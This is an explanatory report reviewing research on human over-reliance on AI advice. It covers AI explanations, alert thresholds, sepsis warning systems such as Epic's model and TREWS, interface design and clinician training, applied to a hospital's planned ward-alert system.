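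Eye tracking showed that when the suggestions came with reasons, the share of time people spent looking at the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, and the share they spent on the shift plan itself fell from 73% to 65%. The plan would show a manager if a suggestion left the night shift without an experienced nurse. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons reassured people and replaced checking. That fits the data, though people may also have needed less time on the plan because the reasons showed them where to look.

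A larger online study suggests that people often don't read explanations at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it.

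Participants had little reason to read as far as the hidden instruction, because it was in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. In general, people spent about twice as long on the AI's suggestion when it contradicted them. Explanations may therefore matter most in disagreements, and the hospital would learn little about disagreements from an experiment made up mostly of easy cases.

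People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the most persuasive explanations did not help them do so. People with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Their combined score on the two reliance measures described earlier would be 1.03, where random switching scores 1. People with experience of AI did better with the same text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

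The written explanations contained the same information as the bar charts and coloured highlighting shown to other participants, so some of their persuasiveness came from the format. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer a different question and analysed these patterns afterwards, so the figures for small subgroups are especially uncertain.

Professional experience does not guarantee better judgement either. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting \[this\] fundamentally biased system*, tested a simulated system that predicts where crimes will happen. Retired Dutch police officers reported more trust in the system when it gave an explanation combining text and pictures, but their decisions did not improve. Only 12 officers took part, spread over four versions of the system. The study also included 180 members of the public,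 and no form of explanation helped either group trust the system appropriately.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model usually explains its answers, even when nobody asks. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how these explanations affect people who don't already know the answer. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

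The middle two columns of the table below show how often people's final answers were correct. The last two columns combine those figures for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time.

| What Theta gave | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% | Overall, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
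| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, which is much closer to calibrated trust. With an AI as unreliable as Theta, sources alone gave the best overall result. If the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, giving both sources and explanations would do better, because the extra agreement would usually be with correct answers. This assumes that people would treat a more reliable AI the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test. For an authoriser who cares most about rare, serious errors, the column for wrong answers matters more than either total.

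Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People who click may simply be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. All the sources were also real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources could easily do harm by making a wrong answer look well researched.

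People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction, and these arose by chance, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. The explanations date from the summer of 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have fewer such clues that an answer is wrong.

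### Whether explanations expose a biased model

One of the strongest arguments for explanations in medicine is that they could reveal when a model is using the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged some cases alone and some with an AI's predictions. Half of them also saw image explanations with the predictions, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

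The researchers also made some of the models systematically biased. One, for instance, favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The image explanations for these models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
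|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% that clinicians scored without AI. With the biased models, explanations recovered 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may therefore have given some protection, but even a 7.2-point gain would have reversed less than two thirds of the drop those models caused. The clinicians worked online, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. They might catch more errors on a ward, or fewer when working late at night.

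For the ward system, this means the hospital can't rely on nurses or doctors to catch bias just because the screen shows what influenced the score. The hospital has to test for bias itself, for example by comparing error rates for older and younger patients before staff start using the system.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Explanations help in some experiments, and this seems to be in large part because they reduce the effort of checking the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from checking. If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the original task, accepting the answer without checking it is a fairly sensible way to save time.

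"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. The AI suggested which exit the maze led to, and its explanation was a route drawn through the maze. On hard mazes, where tracing the route was much quicker than solving the maze, the explanation led people to accept fewer wrong answers. On easy mazes it made little difference, because people could solve them about as quickly as they could check the route. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people relied on the AI more carefully when more money was at stake.

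Factory inspection is similar. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people looked for defects in photographs of electronic products. Non-experts who were shown where the AI had detected a defect identified faulty products more precisely than those who were shown only its overall assessment. The typical decision took about 4.5 seconds with or without the location. An inspector who knows where a suspected scratch is can check that spot.

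Most of the explanations that failed offered no such check. A chart may show that income was the main factor in a loan recommendation, but the user still has to judge the whole application to know whether the recommendation is right. In the loan experiment described earlier, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at choosing when to. Similarly, the highlighted X-rays showed which parts of the image had influenced the model, but the clinician still had to make the diagnosis to know whether the model was right.

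Suppose a nurse on a ward receives 20 alerts in a shift. Reviewing the patient's full record for every alert would take more than three hours, at ten minutes each, so nobody will do it. If each alert names the reading that triggered it and the time it was taken, the nurse can check that reading at the bedside in perhaps 30 seconds, or ten minutes for the whole shift. This would catch a slipped sensor or a mistyped blood result. It would not catch a patient the system had missed, because there would be no alert to check. It also would not show that the software had ignored a new medicine, unless the explanation listed what the software had not considered.

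Even an easy check is useful only if people do it, and most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues ignored links that were one click away. The hospital's experiment should therefore record whether nurses do the check, as well as whether their decisions improve.

### Validation, explanation or a simpler model

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction. For example, a highlighted area on an X-ray doesn't show what the model found there, so doctors assume it was whatever they would have found important themselves. The researchers would instead rely on thorough validation, which tests how well the system performs on different groups of patients and in different hospitals. They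 still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model.

Medicine has long accepted this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The later experiments also support much of the argument. The most careful studies in Haag's analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations gave little protection from bias.

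But validation measures average accuracy. If a system is right 95% of the time, a doctor still doesn't know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The average may also stop being accurate when the hospital changes its blood-testing equipment or the supplier updates the model. Explanations have not proved very good at helping doctors tell when the system is wrong, and a simple warning about missing data may work better.

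In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start, rather than opaque models that users must either trust or try to explain. She points out that an explanation which matched an opaque model in every case would be as complex as the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and users can't tell which. She disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well, and anyone could see if the court had entered a wrong age.

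Her case is strongest for systems like the ward's, which work from a table of readings. It is harder to apply to language models, because no readable model comes close to matching their abilities. A readable model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple version worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Most of the studies in Haag's analysis tested explanations added to an opaque model, so they reveal little about how people use readable ones.

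Apart from any gain in accuracy, an explanation can help people challenge a decision. Atf and Lewis distinguish explainability, which concerns how a model works, from "explicability", which gives the people a decision affects the means to understand and challenge it. A patient refused a bed in intensive care, for instance, could use a list of the facts behind the decision to point out a mistake. The three-group experiment wouldn't measure this benefit, because the challenge comes after the decision. The hospital could test it separately by planting one false fact in each of a set of old cases and comparing how many people find it with and without the explanation.

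If an explanation is unfaithful, a patient might base an appeal on something that had no influence on the result. Explanations can also discourage complaints. Rollwagen and colleagues warn that giving reasons for scheduling suggestions could make a shift plan seem fairer than it is, hiding a problem that nurses would otherwise have raised.

Hospitals and suppliers can't hand responsibility for a model's errors to the user by adding an explanation to the screen. After a mistake, a hospital might argue that the nurse should have realised the alert was wrong because the screen showed why the system had raised it. The evidence gives little support for that argument, since clinicians with biased AI models lost about nine points of accuracy even when they were shown explanations.

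## Designing the interface and its alerts

An explanation helps a nurse only if the nurse sees it while still deciding what to do. That depends on design choices such as which screen the output appears on and how often it interrupts.

### Where the output appears

An AI system's output usually belongs on the screen people already have open for the task. If a ward's system has a separate log-in that takes 40 seconds, a nurse who logs in for each of 20 alerts in a shift spends more than 13 minutes doing so. In *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, Ferre, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend building AI output into the ultrasound machine's display without adding steps. This is expert advice rather than a test result, but they cite a survey of 1,154 health professionals in which poor fit with existing work was a major barrier.

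The output should also appear where people can act on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect sepsis. Its page in the patient's electronic record has three sections: one for the nurse's assessment, one for the doctor's evaluation and one for managing treatment (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). A doctor who agrees with an alert can order treatment on the same page.

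A prominent output can distract people from the evidence. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues gave 16 health professionals charts of a made-up patient's blood pressure, sleep and exercise, with and without AI-written summaries. The participants valued the summaries as a quick overview before exploring the charts, but worried about over-reliance. When the researchers later generated 35 more summaries, the averages they reported were off by a mean of about 4%. A doctor can catch an error like that if the chart is next to the summary, but only by looking at the chart. In the nurse-scheduling study, however, ward managers looked less at the shift plan when suggestions came with reasons.

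### When to interrupt

The hospital has to choose the risk score at which the software interrupts a nurse. Suppose it tests the ward system on its own records and finds that it catches 80% of deteriorating patients, not the 90% the developer reported. Its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it correctly raises no alert, is 90%. Raising the threshold would reduce the sensitivity to 65% and increase the specificity to 97%. For 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate, the results would be:

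| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 16 | 13 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| All alerts | 114 | 42 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 31% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 7 |

In theory, the higher threshold spares nurses 69 false alerts but misses three more patients. If nurses respond to every alert, an authoriser could reasonably reject the higher threshold. But false alerts also affect how nurses respond to correct ones.

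False alarms teach people to ignore alerts. A nurse who checks on a patient who turns out to be well loses a few minutes for nothing, while ignoring an alert usually does no harm, because 86% of alerts are false at the lower threshold. In laboratory experiments in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that the share of alarms most people responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If nurses did the same, they would act on 14% of alerts at the lower threshold and reach about two of the 16 patients. At the higher threshold, they would act on 31% and reach four of the 13.

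Real nurses would probably do better than that, because they can often see which patients look ill. If they can't tell correct alerts from false ones, the lower threshold helps more patients only when their response rate is at least 81% of what it would be at the higher threshold (13 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.81). A hospital that knows its response rates therefore has a better basis for choosing a threshold than sensitivity alone.

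It could also use both thresholds. The software would interrupt nurses only for patients above the higher one, and put those between the two on a list for the next round of observations. The list would have about 72 names, including three patients who will deteriorate. It would disrupt nurses much less than 72 interruptions, but somebody would have to read it, and a patient who is getting worse quickly might not be able to wait.

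An alert can also come too early for anyone to check. Doctors in the TREWS study wanted to confirm a warning by examining the patient, so the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it gave doctors less warning. The lost time could be serious, because each hour of delay in treating sepsis can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

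### Two sepsis warning systems

The best-known failure is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

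The model would have raised alerts in 6,971 of the Michigan stays and caught 843 sepsis cases, so about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis, and a correct alert about someone already on antibiotics is another interruption for a busy doctor. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 flagged stays.

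These results differed from Epic's own partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital reading a supplier's accuracy figure therefore needs to know what the supplier counted as a case and when.

The number of alerts can also change without anyone adjusting the threshold. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's model jumped at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

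Clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts that TREWS raised over two years. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6–45% for most other systems. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023.

These percentages measure how often doctors looked at alerts, not whether patients benefited, since a doctor who opens the TREWS page and dismisses the alert has still evaluated it. The evidence Mirugwe cites for TREWS reducing deaths is a cohort study, though Mirugwe calls it a trial. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. Clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patient, or on better-staffed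 shifts, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

It is also unclear why staff responded better to TREWS. Mirugwe emphasises that the TREWS developers worked with clinicians from the start, but accepts that the two systems differed in their data, prediction target and the support they received. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals, and all of them preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. Most could not explain how its model differed from the old rules, but this didn't put them off. They had seen it work, heard colleagues recommend it and been able to question the people who built it. The research team included people from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, so independent interviews would be useful.

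Both systems have changed since. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The second version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

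The new model may not feel much better to the people who get its alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. At Michigan the figure was 13%, almost the same as the 12% in the earlier study, although the new model caught nearly twice the share of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But nurses responding to the alerts there would still have found that about seven in eight flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

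Repeated alerts make this worse. Epic's software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, and if no alerts were silenced, staff would deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing further alerts about the same patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the number, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It could also hide a real change in the patient's condition, so the hospital might allow a new alert during that time if the score rises sharply.

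In April 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device for sale, which is part of the TREWS platform according to Medical Device Network. In the test that the FDA (2026) published with its decision, the device flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and left 89.5% of other patients unflagged, very close to the results at the lower threshold in the ward example. About 3% of patients had sepsis, and 11.7% of the flags were correct, or about 19% if each patient visit counts only once. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, so the hospital should ask which one it is getting.

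The device missed one of the targets the company had set in advance. The 95% interval for sensitivity was supposed to lie entirely above 80%, but it ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device on its overall performance, as substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Alerts with many false alarms can still be worthwhile. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies in which introducing sepsis alerts was associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% interval 9% to 29%). Hospitals that introduce alerts may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction.

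### Help that nobody asked for

Even accurate help can put people off if they didn't ask for it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 US workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others that it had offered help unprompted. Two other groups read the same scenarios with a human colleague instead of ChatGPT.

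Unsolicited help from the AI made people feel about a quarter of a standard deviation more threatened than help they had asked for, and their willingness to accept it was about a third of a standard deviation lower. The researchers measured threat with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Unsolicited help was just as threatening from a colleague as from the AI, but when people had asked for help, they found the AI more threatening than the colleague.

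In a second experiment, with 571 workers, Harari and Amir found that asking permission first did not make an AI's unrequested help significantly less threatening. An AI that offered to draft the presentation and one that had already drafted it were both more threatening than one that waited for a request.

Participants only read about these situations and said what they would do, so the experiments do not show that anyone would abandon a real tool. Giving a presentation also displays a person's ability in a way that taking a patient's pulse does not. The clinicians who used TREWS got alerts they had not asked for, but they described the system as a "second pair of eyes" and did not feel it threatened their judgement.

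The wording of an alert may explain part of the difference. "Bed 12: heart rate up from 85 to 120 since noon" tells the nurse about a patient. "You may have missed a deteriorating patient" could carry the same information, but sounds like criticism. The hospital could also show some outputs, such as suggested care plans, only on request, though an alert about sudden deterioration has to interrupt.

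### Judging before seeing the advice

Some interfaces have features, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they can accept the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One design made people decide before they saw the advice, another showed the advice only if they clicked for it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

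The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, though people still accepted some wrong answers. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing designs may be less helpful to the colleagues who most need them.

A 30-second wait on each of the 114 alerts in the ward example would take 57 minutes of staff time. At the higher threshold, with 42 alerts, the waits would take 21 minutes.

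People who make a judgement before seeing an AI's suggestion may not stick to it. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and gave a final answer after getting one of six kinds of extra support.

| | First answer right | Still right after AI's suggestion | First answer wrong | Corrected after AI's suggestion |
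|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1,193 | 1,131 | 481 | 200 |
| AI wrong | 203 | 109 | 283 | 19 |

When people were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer only 42% of the time. Their two reliance scores, 0.42 for correcting wrong answers and 0.54 for keeping right ones, add up to slightly less than the 1 expected from random switching, so people showed no ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

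Asking staff for their own judgement first also can't work for ward alerts, because the alert itself reveals the software's assessment. It suits a doctor who has half an hour to decide whether to move a patient to intensive care. The doctor could record "move", "stay" or "unsure" before the risk score appears. Requiring this in one case out of ten would limit the annoyance and give the hospital the initial judgements it needs to measure how much doctors rely on the score.

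### Showing uncertainty

Of the six kinds of support that Chen and colleagues tested, showing confidence levels had the clearest evidence of improving accuracy. The paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent about which of the others helped. Only 18 people used each kind. The confidence display also included an estimate of the user's own performance, so the benefit may not have come from the AI's confidence alone. Participants rated a design in which the AI asked them reflective questions much lower for ease and usefulness than a plain text explanation (3.9 versus 5.4).

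Other evidence suggests that a confidence display can improve trust without improving decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed an AI more when it showed high confidence, but that their decisions were no more accurate overall. If the same cases are difficult for both people and the AI, users who are warned that the AI is unsure fall back on their own judgement, which is no better than the AI's.

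The display has to make clear what a score means on the ward where it is used. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's new model, one of the four health systems would need a threshold of 14 and another would need 37. A score of 30 would raise an alert at the first but not at the second, and a nurse who moved between them could easily misread it. A sentence such as "about 3 in 10 patients with this alert deteriorate within 12 hours" would be easier to interpret, provided the hospital keeps the figure up to date.

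The software also needs a way to show when it cannot give a reliable score. Epic advises hospitals not to use its new model's scores in a patient's first hour of evaluation if there is no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour. For those patients, "No score yet: waiting for blood count" would be less misleading than a low number, and would give the nurse a reason to ask the laboratory for the result.

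Finally, a threshold can make a small difference look like a big one. If the ward system raises an alert at 30%, a patient at 31% triggers one and a patient at 29% doesn't, though their risks are practically the same. Showing the trend over the past few hours would help a nurse notice a patient who has climbed from 10% to 29%.

### Questioning, correcting and rejecting the output

A doctor who gets a TREWS alert can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. Pausing lets a doctor wait for a blood result without having to guess or leave the alert open. One doctor complained that the rule-based alert, which TREWS replaced, prompted staff to reorder a lactate test every time they opened the patient's chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

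Rejecting an output should take about as much effort as accepting it. If a nurse can accept an alert with one tap but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the interface encourages over-reliance. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "sensor fault", "already treated" and "patient looks well", would take a few seconds and show the hospital what to fix. Nurses will choose the safest-looking reason if they think managers may use their answers against them, so the hospital has to tell them who will see these records.

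Users should also be able to correct the data behind an alert, not only dismiss it. For example, if a finger sensor has slipped off, the nurse should be able to mark the reading as wrong and have the software recalculate the score. If the nurse only dismisses the alert, the false reading stays in the record and may trigger another alert for the next nurse.

People sometimes want to question an output before they decide. Pakianathan and colleagues tested a system with a chat where staff could ask for comparisons, such as exercise against time spent sitting, and get a chart in reply. The researchers stopped the system from recommending treatment. That limit seems sensible, because in the loan experiment, chatting with an AI about its recommendation made people less likely to reject bad advice.

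Some clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues said they might act on earlier warnings after dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could send each doctor a monthly list of the alerts they dismissed and what happened to those patients. The list should include patients who stayed well, because listing only the mistaken dismissals would make the system look better than it is.

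### Advice that matches the user's own strategy

People may also reject correct advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because there are often several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. A controller can turn either aircraft or change its altitude or speed, and experienced controllers develop their own preferences.

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between how a system and its user solve problems. To test its effect, they recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator. They later showed the controllers disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that supposedly came from automation. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated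 them higher and responded to them faster.

Controllers turned down some of the solutions they had used themselves earlier. They would therefore still reject some solutions from a system that copied each of them perfectly, either because they distrust automation or because they don't always solve the same problem the same way.

MAHALO, an EU-funded project that ran from 2020 to 2022, extended the idea with machine learning. Its researchers built a system that could learn from an individual controller or from a group, and compared the advice based on this learning with software-optimised solutions. They also varied how much the display explained the advice. The results were mixed, and controllers did not reliably accept advice more often when it was more personal.

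The main objection to strategy matching is that it can discard better solutions. Suppose the software can resolve each of 100 conflicts with a route one minute shorter than the controller's usual one. If controllers accept this unfamiliar advice 60% of the time, flights save 60 minutes in total. If the software copies the controllers' habits instead, acceptance may rise to 90%, but the saving falls to zero. Judging the software by acceptance rate alone would therefore favor the version that saves no time.

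Matched advice may still help a controller who is overloaded, because confirming a familiar solution is quicker than working one out. But it also repeats the controller's bad habits and is no longer an independent opinion. A hospital would have the same problem if its ward system learned from the doctor on duty, and that doctor tended to send patients to intensive care too late.

As a compromise, the software could look for the best solution first and consider familiarity only when two options are about equally good. If the better option is unfamiliar, the display could put it beside the controller's usual one and show the difference, such as "one minute shorter, same separation". The controller could then check the benefit before giving up a method that works. The comparison takes time to read, so it suits conflicts that are still several minutes away. When two aircraft are already close,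 a safe solution that the controller recognises at once may be better than an unfamiliar one with a shorter route.

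## Training users and decision makers

Good interface design reduces what people have to learn about an AI system, but they can't learn everything they need from the interface. Nurses need to know which patients the ward system tends to miss, and they need practice working without it. The medical director needs to be able to tell strong test evidence from weak.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy directive usually called JSP 936, states that training should help users understand a system's behaviour, performance and limitations, and calibrate their trust in it under different conditions (paragraph 129). "Users" here includes the people who decide whether to employ the system. The Ministry also considers it essential to train people on a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases (rare or extreme situations) that put the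 team of people and AI under stress and trigger "reversionary ways of working", or fallback methods.

Paragraph 130 applies the same aims to training needs analysis, but uses "should", which in JSP 936 means good practice rather than a requirement. Paragraph 131 suggests considering training in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour. A project that does this must provide assurance for each team separately. If the ward system adapted to each doctor, for example, evidence from one doctor's cases would not be enough to approve its use with another.

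### Training needs analysis

A training needs analysis compares what people have to be able to do with what they can already do. For an AI system, it can start with the decisions people make and the mistakes they are likely to make. The ward system's might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know | Likely error | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a doctor after an alert? | Ward nurse | How often alerts are right, and what causes false ones | Ignoring a correct alert after a run of false ones | Judge old cases with right and wrong alerts |
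| Worry about a patient with no alert? | Ward nurse | Which patients the software misses | Treating silence as an all-clear | Spot a patient whose blood results never arrived |
| Move a patient to intensive care? | Doctor | What the score leaves out | Letting the score replace an examination | Decide before and after seeing a wrong score |
| What to do when the system fails? | Nurse in charge | The paper scoring chart and who to phone | Waiting for the system to come back | Run a simulated shift without it |
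| Permit, restrict or withdraw the system? | Medical director | How the supplier tested it, and on whom | Accepting an average that hides a weak spot | Find the flaws in a sample test report |

The hospital can fill in much of the "likely error" column from its own records, such as the reasons nurses give for dismissing alerts. The test has to resemble the decision a nurse will face, such as whether to call a doctor at 3 a.m. A quiz on how machine learning works would reveal little about what the nurse will do.

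It makes sense to give people the test before the course, so that anyone who passes can skip the parts they know. If most nurses pass and still don't open the AI system's alerts, the hospital has learned, before paying for the course, that training isn't the barrier.

### General AI literacy and training for one job

General AI literacy covers things that apply to many systems, such as how models learn from data and why they make confident mistakes. A hospital can buy a course on this, but it will probably have to write its own training on the system its wards use, because no outside course will cover local problems such as finger sensors that keep slipping off on the surgical ward.

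People with general AI training use AI more. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 756 people in the field and found that 58% of those with formal AI training used AI at least weekly, compared with 21% of the rest. But only 57 respondents had such training, and people who already like AI may be more likely to sign up for courses.

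Two randomised trials in Pakistan, both involving doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, are more informative about what happens after training. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Pakistani university LUMS, led the team behind the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Sixty licensed doctors took part and 58 finished. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, and half could consult GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

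Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

GPT-4o by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, but doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the AI seemed to have missed. They would be good material for a course, because a doctor who could recognise such cases, and defer to the AI in most of the others, would do better than either the doctor or the AI alone.

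The researchers conclude that AI education is critical, but the trial did not test this, because both groups had taken the course. Testing this would require a group of untrained doctors with the same access to GPT-4o. An earlier US trial of 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant benefit from a language model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives that trial's median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The Pakistani course may not explain the difference between the two trials' results, because the trials used different models and the Pakistani doctors' much lower scores without AI left more room for improvement.

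The second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

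Doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the difference in the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. Doctors who got some flawed recommendations also got the main diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

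The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a bigger loss. It also had no group without AI, so the doctors who got flawed advice might have done worse without any advice. But 20 hours is far more training than most hospitals will offer, and it still left doctors vulnerable to errors in advice they were free to ignore.

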